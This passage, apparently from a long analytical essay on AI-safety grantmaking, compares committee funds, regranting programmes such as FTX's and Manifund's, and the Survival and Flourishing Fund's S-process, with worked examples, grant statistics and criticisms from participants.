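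The fund's side replied that many of its most valuable grants needed a fast answer, and that some applications took much longer to assess than others. A fixed round would delay the easy ones unnecessarily, and the difficult ones might miss the deadline. Bergal also believed that rolling applications had greatly increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that other funders never saw. Hepburn's answer was to separate urgent requests from ordinary ones, which seems right. Rolling applications work well with steady income and reliable staff, both of which the fund lacked in 2023.

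Reported processing times had improved by early 2024. Parikh reported a mean of 25 days and a median of 20 for applications to all of EA Funds' programmes in the previous 90 days. A commenter pointed out that recent applications can't show long waits. Someone who applied 40 days ago and is still waiting counts as 40 days, even if the answer eventually takes 200. Parikh had checked open and closed cases separately and found differences of no more than ten days, but that doesn't fully remove the bias. Respondents to the feedback form rated processing time 4.6 out of 5 on average, although people who had given up on the fund were presumably less likely to fill it in.

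Legal questions caused some of the longest delays. The 2024 complaint came from an applicant who wanted to provide mental health support and had stopped taking new clients while waiting. Parikh said the sister fund had rejected the original request, then looked for another version that its lawyers could defend as a public benefit. He concluded that a plain rejection would have been kinder, even if it made funding less likely.

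### Why the managers closed the fund

Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026. The fund was one of very few making AI-safety grants when it started, but other funders had since set up large programmes for researchers, policy work and people changing careers. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons. Part-time committees are vulnerable to this because the outside work that gives members good judgment also competes for their time.

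The remaining reason was the host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most grants caused it no difficulty, but many of those Parikh liked best went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. Such grants took more legal work and put the charity at greater risk, sometimes including its reputation. Over time, he found himself adjusting what he would even consider to suit the charity. He calls this a reasonable trade for the charity, but one he no longer wanted to make himself. Donors couldn't see this adjustment in the grants database, which can't list applications that a manager never seriously considered.

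EA Funds also retired the name because Parikh wanted donors to judge the new team on its own grants rather than its predecessors' reputation.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers allocated $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's purpose, partly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where they could still influence the choices. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees of 5% on the old fund's money, which were worth at most $140,000. A commenter welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, the people choosing grants were likely to be friends or former colleagues of the recipients.

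### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund assigns grantmaking to full-time staff. Its leader, Lowe Lundin, previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. EA Funds was also hiring an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. EA Funds modelled the new fund on its Animal Welfare Fund, and credited that fund's growth mainly to Karolina Sarek, who became its full-time head and hired a team.

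*Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's page, lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds expects few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. The initial $0.9 million would pay for only 12 grants of $75,000 each, so the fund needs new donors soon. It accepts applications at any time, as the old fund did.

Lundin's experience is mostly in grantmaking and investment, so Parikh's doubts about full-time grantmakers apply here. But Parikh also says that small grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism benefit greatly from dedicated staff, and he is advising the new fund. For grants of this size, reliability may matter more than deep technical views, because a first $25,000 does little good if it arrives after the applicant has taken another job.

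It is too early to tell whether applicants will get faster or more predictable answers. EA Funds has deliberately set no target for response times and warned of delays in the first few months. It promised figures in its first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, but had not published one by early December. The legal constraints remain because the host charity is the same. Parikh says that unusual grants are still within the fund's scope and that the charity is working on better procedures for them.

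Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and then relied on it for its recommendations. *Effective Altruism Funds*, its page on the successor, says this verdict doesn't carry over. Giving What We Can plans a new evaluation, most likely in early 2027, and for now lists the fund without recommending it. It sees the old managers' seed grant as a good sign, since they could have spent the money themselves. The grant is some evidence of confidence, but Parikh also wanted to ensure that the old fund's applicants still had somewhere to apply.

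### Other pooled funds

Donors who preferred the old committee can give to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some of the committee's managers continue part-time. Its procedure is almost identical to the old one. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, an investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the average must exceed a threshold between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check approved grants for legal and similar issues, and almost all pass. The managers also try to screen out work that could speed up AI development or help companies make dangerous systems look safe. They may still face the old constraints, since a $530,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn to the ARM Fund went to the Centre for Effective Altruism's US charity.

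JueYan Zhang manages the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Before giving to it, a donor should ask which grants Zhang can approve alone and who, if anyone, can block a grant.

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies and several philanthropic donors, including Tallinn, set up the fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed the money at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million. They receive an average of more than $450,000 each, about ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

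The AI Safety Fund asks for proposals on chosen subjects, such as biosecurity or the evaluation of AI agents, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund considered almost any idea. Several of the AI Safety Fund's grants pay for tests of what advanced models can do, including whether they could help someone cause large-scale harm. Now that Meridian is gone, the Forum, which was founded by developers of such models, manages those grants. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

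## Regranting: budgets given to individuals

Regranting lets one person decide on a grant without a committee, so a regrantor can fund a project even if every other expert would turn it down.

Suppose five experts independently assess an unusual but excellent project, and each has a 30% chance of recognising that it is excellent. A majority will back it only 16% of the time, but at least one expert will back it 83% of the time. A committee that votes will therefore usually reject the project, while five regrantors will usually fund it. If the project is bad and each expert has a 10% chance of mistaking it for excellent, a majority will make that mistake less than 1% of the time, but at least one expert will make it 41% of the time.

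Whether this is a good trade depends on how many bad projects apply. If the five experts see 100 excellent projects and 1,000 bad ones, the one-champion rule funds about 67 more excellent projects than a majority vote would, but also about 400 more bad ones. If all grants cost the same and bad projects only waste money, an excellent project has to be worth about seven times its cost to justify the rule. Someone who believes in hits-based giving may find that easy to accept, but it is harder to accept when projects could do harm, because a single over-optimistic regrantor can start one. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

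The real difference is probably smaller than in this example. Regrantors rarely all see the same proposals, and people who know one another tend to share blind spots. Each regrantor's budget also limits how much one person can waste.

### The FTX Future Fund's trial

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed mostly by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the first large regranting programme. The programme began in February 2022 with 21 regrantors, on terms set out in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*. Most regrantors could spend between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and any money left after six months went back to the fund. They had to find projects and deal with applicants themselves. The fund's staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems, and were less likely to approve grants to organisations that other funders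 already supported. The fund paid regrantors for their work and kept their names private.

By June 2022 the Future Fund's regranting programme had more than 100 regrantors and over $100 million set aside for them (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). The regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, of which $11 million went to AI. Eleven large grants accounted for $23 million of the total, while the 110 grants under $50,000 accounted for about $2 million.

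Staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within a day, in time for him to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm.

The fund's staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, even without deferring much to the regrantor, but that they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of them. This suggests that regranting helped the fund mainly by finding projects, and that the regrantor's freedom to overrule everyone else may have mattered for only about a fifth of the money.

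Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, which drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants. That comparison excludes the regrantors' own hours. The regrantors' pay depended partly on whether the fund later supported the same projects, which rewarded them for spotting promising work early but also for guessing what the staff would like.

Beckstead and colleagues planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in October. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned, so their favourable assessment of regranting is based on impressions formed after about four months.

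FTX's collapse hurt people in all of the fund's programmes. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites a person familiar with the fund who put its unpaid promises at about $90 million. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just started a PhD at Cambridge and was waiting for a $158,000 grant. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, but he couldn't and left the next day.

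Grantees who had already been paid could still lose the money, because US bankruptcy law can force recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. The pandemic charity 1Day Sooner left $350,000 unspent while it waited to see what would happen. BERI, which supports research on existential risk, returned everything it had received from FTX after settlement proceedings. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, although a grantee in New Zealand commented that other countries' laws might allow longer.

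Spreading the decisions among more than 100 people did not protect grantees from any of this, because one man's fortune funded nearly all the grants.

### A Manifund grant, step by step

Manifund launched its own programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor. Each regrantor received between $50,000 and $400,000.

Manifund looks for regrantors with good judgment, useful contacts and enough free time, ideally at least five hours a month. It mostly prefers people who can't easily get money for their ideas elsewhere. Donors can leave the choice to Manifund, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate someone new. In 2025 the first ten regrantors had budgets of at least $100,000 each.

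Applicants can post a proposal on Manifund's website, where anyone can comment, or a regrantor can invite one. In 2025 a group of filmmakers proposed a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control to AI little by little, without a sudden takeover. A committee of AI researchers might well have refused to pay for a film, but Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, gave it $97,000, and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, added $3,000. Leech explained publicly that he admired the team's earlier work and could confirm that their AI-assisted methods cost less than a tenth as much as traditional filmmaking.

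Manifund then checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable purpose, which rules out political campaigns. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but says it defers strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though these get closer scrutiny. After approval, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it.

Manifund makes everything about a grant public, including the names of the regrantor and grantee, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, began letting grantees stay out of its reports. Manifund's approach makes it easier to hold regrantors to account, but anyone who needs privacy has to apply elsewhere. One commenter on the 2023 launch thought a grant for medical expenses should not have been public. Another pointed out that this openness is much worse for people with rare names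 than for people with common ones.

### Where the money went

By July 2026 Manifund's 22 regrantors had made 331 grants, totaling $5.1 million, to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. That is an average of about $25,400 per project and about $15,400 per grant, which is a little over a third of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

The 2025 programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, paid out $2.0 million in 146 grants. Manifund had said it wanted to seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000 each. Most grants were of roughly that size or smaller, with a median of about $6,500, and only six exceeded $50,000. But those six accounted for about a third of the money, and several regrantors often backed the same project. Adding up the grants by recipient gives this:

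| Recipient | Total | Regrantors | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Strategy research on superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | An early-stage research group in Sydney |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | The LessWrong forum, an event venue and other projects |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Training for new safety researchers |
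| Feature film | $100,000 | 2 | A story about gradual disempowerment |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Interactive explanations of AI |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | How AIs should treat agents they can't interact with |
| Asterisk fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | A fellowship for writing blogs about AI |
| 80 other projects | $871,000 | 1 to 4 each | About $10,900 each on average |

Eight of the 88 projects received 56% of the money. Some of these, such as Lyptus, were the kind of new work the programme exists to support, but Forethought fits that aim less well. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and gave Forethought $100,000, wrote that its work had already been among the biggest influences on his own research. Forethought, Lightcone and Apart, which already had track records, together received 31% of the total.

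Manifund's guidance discourages grants to organisations that have raised more than $1 million, because larger funders should already know about them. It allows for cases where a large funder knows of a good project but can't support it, and some regrantors relied on that reasoning. Two of Lightcone's backers wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual sources, and Leech made a similar point about groups like Apart. An older organisation that large funders avoid may need the money as badly as a new one. Still, a donor who expected to fund undiscovered projects might be surprised by how much went to well-known recipients.

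The regrantors also used their budgets very differently. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, made 38 grants averaging less than $6,000, several of them for travel to conferences. Alexandra Bates made two grants of $50,000, to Forethought and Lightcone. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, had wanted to fund individuals studying whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. His largest grant of the period, made in December 2025, instead gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone. He acknowledged that this was outside the category he had planned to fund.

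### The case for part-time grantmakers

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is the right comparison for a donor with new money to give, because a well-funded committee would spend it on projects near its funding threshold, while a new regrantor could spend it on the best project she knows of.

For this to work, she has to know of something good that the professional has missed or wrongly rejected. That is plausible for a first grant or two, since researchers meet students and colleagues no foundation has heard of, but it becomes less plausible as the budget grows. Hobbhahn had made only about $41,000 of grants in the 2025 programme when he turned to Lightcone. He may have run short of the projects he was looking for, or of time to find them.

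Regrantors can also act before anyone applies. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, asked Forethought to submit a proposal and then gave it $200,000. He gave $60,000 to the Asterisk fellowship because he thought other funders had overlooked it. Manifund says a regranting programme is easier to expand than a foundation because it can give out new budgets without hiring and managing staff. It also cites early grants to projects that larger funders later supported, including $143,000 for the research group Timaeus.

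Another attraction is that budgets can grow with results. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* proposed larger budgets for regrantors who performed well, both as a reward and as a measure of their record. But research grants can take years to show results. Within about a month of the 2023 launch, Manifund's *What we're funding weeks 2-4* announced $50,000 increases for two regrantors, long before anyone could have known how their grants would turn out. Those increases must have been based on how sensible the choices looked or how active the regrantors were.

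### The objections

Regrantors have little time to assess grants. Five hours a month is 75 hours over the 15 months of the 2025 programme. At that pace, Kidd would have had about two hours for each of his 38 grants, even if he spent no time on the proposals he turned down. Two hours is plenty to assess a $600 conference trip but very little to assess a new organisation.

Some regrantors make no grants. More than half of the FTX Future Fund's regrantors had made none by June 2022. Manifund's *What we're funding week 1* expressed disappointment at how little money had moved, and Chen called slow spending one of his main worries about the programme. Three of the first ten people Manifund announced for 2025 don't appear in that programme's list of grants, although they may never have taken up their budgets. Manifund's regrantors were unpaid, at least at the start. Chen had considered paying them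 but suspected that the FTX scheme had created bad incentives.

A commenter who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund preferred its system of averaging votes and felt more effective working in a team. They suggested letting regrantors work together and hiring someone full-time to gather information about applicants for all the regrantors. Chen agreed that voting made sense for larger grants, perhaps those above $100,000, but wanted small ones to move quickly. Manifund never made this a rule, and Nanda could grant $200,000 to Forethought without anyone else's vote.

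The local knowledge that makes regranting attractive also keeps money within social circles. Manifund tells regrantors that good grants often come from their own networks. Several of the 2025 regrantors had previously received Manifund grants, and one of the first budgets went to Chen's wife, which drew complaints. An applicant outside those networks depends on a regrantor noticing their proposal on the website.

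Regrantors also follow one another. When Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, backed Timaeus in 2023, two others added money because of his grant and endorsement. Manifund presents this as a benefit of being in the group. In the 2025 programme, the 25 projects with more than one backer received about 64% of the money. All five Forethought grants came in February 2026, and the following month four regrantors each gave about $10,000 to Transluce, which works on AI oversight.

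When a project has several backers, each of them could have examined it, or one could have done so and the rest trusted that person. A donor can't tell which from the amounts and has to read the comments. Even a regrantor who is a project's only backer may rely on other people's judgment. Joel Becker, then at the AI evaluator METR, was the only regrantor to fund Lyptus, and he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Consulting colleagues is probably better than deciding alone, but it means that decisions under the one-champion rule are often closer to those of an informal committee, with no recorded votes or duty to hear the sceptics.

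### New versions in 2026

Manifund sought to raise at least $2 million for 2026, with a target of $5 million. With $5 million, it would give 15 experienced regrantors $200,000 each and 20 more $50,000 each, a total of $4 million before any increases. With only $2 million, it first planned to give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each. It later published a list of 35 people it would like to recruit and proposed giving them $50,000 each, but stressed that not everyone on the list had agreed. Smaller budgets for more people fit the "first $100,000" argument better, though Manifund would have more people to select and supervise. Manifund does not appear to have announced how much it raised.

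Manifund also asked employees of AI companies to supply part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors had worked at these companies and had good ideas but little money to spare, though share sales are now giving them more. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can apply to become a self-funded regrantor. Manifund then provides fiscal sponsorship, prepares the agreements and sends out the money.

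When regrantors supply all the money, they no longer choose on someone else's behalf, and Manifund mostly provides administration. This lets donors use money from a donor-advised fund to support individual researchers without each researcher having to find a fiscal sponsor. Donors can also lend to or invest in companies, and any repayment normally returns to their Manifund account for further grants. For example, JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund used Manifund to arrange a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch.

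Leo Gao, an AI researcher, tried an early version with a programme of $10,000 microgrants. Gao asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. By the time Manifund described the programme in mid-2026, Gao had made ten grants, mostly for technical safety work. Because the grants are so small, many can fail without losing the funder much money. Ten complete failures would cost $100,000, the budget of a single Manifund regrantor in 2025.

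A newer website, grantmaking.ai, is trying to make more of the process public. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, applicants fill in one profile that many funders can use, and reviewers can build a public record of their opinions. The site's first round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with final decisions due by 28 July 2026. The donor Anton Makiievskyi provided the money and Manifund handled the payments, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. Grantees must post public updates every quarter, which Manifund's own regranting rules don't require.

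All three of the round's reviewers, Leech, Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, were already Manifund regrantors. To bring in new people, the organisers set aside $100,000 for the most helpful commenters to give away. They considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another, which would have made it harder for reviewers to copy each other, but decided against it for the first round.

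## The S-process: combining several evaluators' judgments

A regrantor can fund a project that a committee would vote down, but nobody has to tell her why it might be a mistake. The S-process, short for "simulation process", is meant to keep that freedom while adding criticism from other evaluators. Several evaluators study the same applications, question one another's reasoning, and each produce a complete plan for spending the money. The funder then decides how much of each plan to pay for.

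The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used the S-process since 2019, mostly to advise Jaan Tallinn. It calls its evaluators "Recommenders". Lightcone Commons, which opened in the summer of 2026, offers a version of the process to many funders at once.

### From curves to grants

An evaluator starts by drawing a marginal value function for each project she might fund. This curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given what the project has already received. It normally slopes downwards, because a sensible group pays for its most important work first.

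Suppose she has $100,000 to divide between two projects. She values the next $1,000 for project A at 10 − 0.1*x*, where *x* is the amount A already has, in thousands of dollars. She values the next $1,000 for project B at 6 − 0.05*y*, where *y* is the amount B has. The software gives each successive dollar to the project with the highest remaining value:

| Allocated so far | Project A has | Project B has | Value of the next $1,000 |
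|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 for A, 6 for B |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 6 for both |
| $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 5 for both |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 4 for both |

A gets the first $40,000 because its marginal value stays above B's until then. After that, each dollar lowers A's marginal value twice as much as B's, so keeping them equal takes two dollars to B for every dollar to A. The final split solves 10 − 0.1*x* = 6 − 0.05*y* with *x* + *y* = 100. Both projects end at a marginal value of 4, and moving money between them would lower the total value.

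The split does not need to be this precise. The total value of the dollars given is 620 under the best split, 612.5 under an even split (about 1% less), and 500 if everything goes to A. Small errors in a curve therefore reduce the total value only slightly. But an evaluator who believes B works when it doesn't wastes $40,000, and the calculation cannot detect that mistake.

An evaluator draws curves instead of naming two grant sizes because she doesn't yet know her budget. The funder sets each evaluator's budget by drawing similar curves for the evaluators. A funder with $300,000 might give Alice, whose judgment she trusts most, the first $100,000 to allocate and divide the rest equally between Alice and Bob. Alice then has $200,000 and Bob has $100,000. If the funder changes her mind after reading their arguments, the software recalculates every grant, which is the "simulation" in the name.

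Alice and Bob may like the same projects, so the software has to stop them from funding the same need twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm in which the evaluators take turns, each directing money to the best remaining use according to their own curves. If Alice has already given a project all that Bob thinks it needs, Bob's money goes to his next choice. Only the order of an evaluator's preferences counts, so multiplying all her values by ten gets her favourites nothing extra. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for that order directly and calls it a "funding order".

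### Splitting the bill, and cheating on it

When two funders on Lightcone Commons want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the point where one of them would stop. Say one funder has $200,000 and would fund a project up to $90,000, while another has $100,000 and would go up to $60,000. They split the first $60,000 two to one, paying $40,000 and $20,000. The larger funder covers the remaining $30,000 alone, for a total of $70,000. The same rule applies when two evaluators back one project.

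Either funder could gain by hiding an interest in the project. If the smaller funder hides his, the larger one pays the full $90,000. The project loses nothing, and he has $20,000 more for things only he wants. If she hides hers instead, he pays the first $60,000 alone, and she can quietly give the missing $30,000 after the round. The project still gets $90,000, but she pays $30,000 instead of $70,000. If both hide their interest, the project gets nothing from the round.

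A subtler trick is to put less money into the round. If she commits only $100,000 and gives away the other $100,000 privately, the two of them split the first $60,000 equally, and she pays $60,000 instead of $70,000.

The temptation to let another funder pay for a grant depends on how much the funders disagree. Every dollar the first funder saves is a dollar the second can't spend on his next choice, so if she likes his next choice about as much as her own, she gains almost nothing. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* admits that the rule isn't perfect but calls it good enough. When one funder changes a budget or a ranking near the end, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved the result. The other funders can therefore see a late withdrawal, but not an interest that a funder never declared.

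Applicants can also get a bigger grant by presenting a plausible plan for a bigger budget, even if no one thinks better of their work. In the first example, Project B's curve reaches zero at $120,000. If the evaluator had valued B's first dollar the same but believed that B could use only $60,000, she would have drawn 6 − 0.1*y*. B would then have received $30,000 instead of $40,000, even though both grants are well below the amount she thought B could use.

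### What SFF has moved since 2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed about $2 million in its first round. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results add up to roughly $146 million over 12 rounds. SFF publishes an estimate before each round, and the total exceeded the top of that estimate in nine of the 12, though only narrowly in three of those. In the first half of 2023, it distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million. These overshoots probably happen partly because Tallinn can settle the final sum after seeing the evaluators' findings.

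The $146 million includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a round that Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran in 2023. Lightcone used the same method and hoped to give faster answers. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time on the round. It never ran a second one, partly because it couldn't find money for the running costs, which is why Lightcone Commons charges fees.

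### The 2025 round

SFF's largest round so far recommended $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10–20 million. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, which SFF calls tracks. The Main Track had no special theme, the Freedom Track looked for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looked for uses of AI that help people with little power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks the money down like this:

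| Who recommended it | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean | none | none | $3.58M | not applicable |

The three Freedom evaluators directed at least three and a half times as much money as planned, and nearly as much as the six Main Track evaluators. At least $2.2 million of it, and probably much more, must have gone to applications not flagged for freedom, because applications with that flag, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million from all the evaluators together. A surge in freedom projects therefore doesn't explain the increase. SFF says its evaluators crossed track boundaries so often that the labels lost much of their meaning.

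The S-process is designed to allocate money according to the funder's trust in each evaluator. Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each one, and he evidently found the Freedom evaluators' plans more convincing than SFF had predicted. One of the three Freedom evaluators is anonymous. The others are Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. SFF published totals by track, not by person, so outsiders can't tell whether one evaluator directed most of the $13.99 million.

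The size of a grant can depend heavily on having an evaluator who strongly supports it. PIBBSS, a research group, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from the Freedom Track. SecureDNA got $1.5 million, of which the Main Track recommended $1,423,000. An ordinary vote of all 12 evaluators could well have given both much less. SFF says that the system favours projects at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the list doesn't represent the group's average opinion.

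No evaluator has a veto. SFF puts an asterisk on a recommendation when an evaluator wants to disown it publicly, and two recommendations had asterisks in 2025. Zig Zag Technology, recommended for $30,000, had one. Ovelle Bio, a company, had two or more and was still recommended for $667,000. The calculation takes no account of how strongly opponents object. Because some projects in this field could do harm, a funder might want to ask questions about a recommendation with an asterisk, and Tallinn was free to do so.

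The Synthetic Mean has the opposite effect. It is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's, weighted to give each person equal influence. Suppose three evaluators each value a different favourite at 10, the other two favourites at zero, and a fourth project at 7. Each might spend a small budget entirely on their favourite. On the averaged curves, the favourites score 3.3 and the fourth project scores 7, so the Synthetic Mean funds the fourth project first.

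Something like this seems to have happened to FAR AI, a safety research organisation, which received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean. The Centre for the Governance of AI got $431,000 of its $756,000 the same way. The Synthetic Mean had about a tenth of the round's money, so it makes only a modest correction in favour of projects that many evaluators like but none feels strongly about.

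### Speculation grants

A round takes months, so SFF also lets trusted people make fast grants ahead of it. It has about 30 to 40 of these "Speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. If one of them gives a project $20,000 and the round later recommends $100,000, the project receives another $80,000. If the round recommends only $10,000, the project keeps the $20,000 and gets nothing more.

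By the time SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, speculation grants had already delivered $6.15 million of the recommended total, or about 18%. They had also given seven of the recommended organisations a combined $0.59 million more than the evaluators would have. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $433,911 from speculation grants, while the evaluators recommended $289,000. The $0.59 million excludes any speculation grants to projects that the round rejected, so it could understate the error in these fast decisions by one person.

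Speculation grants now also serve to screen applications. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have received one. Evaluators can add other applicants manually but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. A project that appeals to none of the Speculators will therefore seldom reach the evaluators, even though some of them might have supported it.

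### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began making part of its recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. The applicant chooses the rate. At 2x, Tallinn gives $2 for every outside dollar, so a $100,000 pledge requires $50,000 from other donors. SFF wants organisations to depend less on one funder and hopes the match will encourage others to give.

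Twenty-nine organisations received such pledges, worth $8.83 million. Rates varied widely. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x on a pledge of $270,000, so it had to raise $90,000. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25x on $696,000 and needed almost $2.8 million. To claim every pledge in full, the organisations would together have to raise about $15.4 million.

Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the calculation, which counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. This is fair if the match brings in new donations, but it also rewards an organisation that would have raised the $2.8 million anyway. It is hard for evaluators to know whether outside donors would have given regardless, and in the 2026 round some evaluators struggled even with the mechanics.

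### Complaints from inside the 2026 round

SFF expanded again in 2026. It estimated $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness tracks and for three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to announce the main results in September and those of the three themed rounds by the end of November, but does not appear to have published totals for any of them by early December.

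One of the six Main Track evaluators published *SFF is very suboptimal* while the main round was still under way. A colleague from the same round, who calls him Zach, endorsed everything he wrote. Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the organisation that operates the process, replied in the comments.

Zach's first complaint was that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had told evaluators to expect. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds apiece. Ethan replied that evaluators only had to form opinions on 50 applications and skim the rest, and that the workload hadn't otherwise changed. But he also confirmed that there were about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. Even if an evaluator spent all 30 hours on her 50, with no skimming, meetings or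 debates, she would have 36 minutes for each. I think Zach has the stronger argument. An evaluator who wants influence also has a reason to work more than 30 hours, since the funder decides the budgets at the end and is more likely to trust someone who has done more work.

Zach says the applications were so long that he didn't read any in full, and that evaluators often relied on AI summaries. He thinks the form wastes applicants' time and keeps some good projects away. Ethan expects a shorter form to bring in more careless applications, which would take attention from serious ones. That is a real danger when the number of applications has just risen by two-thirds, but a long form doesn't protect evaluators' attention very well if they read only summaries. One commenter, used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, found SFF's form easy by comparison, apart from several near-duplicate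 questions.

The complaint about curves concerns a central part of the method. According to Zach, several evaluators drew functions that didn't express their views. One, whom he describes as smart and experienced, set the value of further money to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant, then changed some of the curves after Zach objected. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the choice made more sense in context.

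A wrong limit can shrink even grants far below it, because the end of a curve helps to determine its slope, as with project B. A limit of $1.7 million can therefore matter even though only one organisation in the 2025 round received more than that from all sources combined. Zach thought the problem was worse for matching pledges. SFF explained the details only at the end, and he expected several evaluators to have left the settings at their default values. Ethan didn't respond to any of this. If Zach is right, some of the final numbers reflect the software's defaults rather than anybody's judgment.

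Zach counted five months from the application deadline to funding decisions. The round runs once a year, so someone who just misses the deadline could wait about 17 months. Ethan pointed to speculation grants, of which Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. These help a project that needs a few months' money, but are much less help to a group that needs a year's budget before it can hire. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had $20,000 in speculation grants in 2025 before a recommendation of $754,000.

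Some of Zach's other criticisms were wrong or overstated. He thought AI had generated the confusing short names for applications, but SFC's staff had written them. He said SFF apparently didn't interview its users; Ethan said it did, though less often than would be useful. Zach also described a separate application for fast money, but this was an optional question on the main form. Finally, he reported that the software regularly deleted his work. SFC's edit log showed one note reverted to an older version and three cut short, which is less than he implied but still bad for a tool that allocates millions of dollars.

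Despite this, Zach guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he considers SFF clearly better than nothing. He wrote before Tallinn made the 2026 decisions, so he judged SFF mainly on earlier rounds and how the process works. He doubted that SFF would improve, and hoped its funders would move to Lightcone Commons if that turned out better.

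### Objections to the method itself

Better software would fix many of those problems. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, Zach asks which problems would remain, and compares the S-process with an ordinary foundation, where a funder gives permanent staff broad directions and leaves the details to them.

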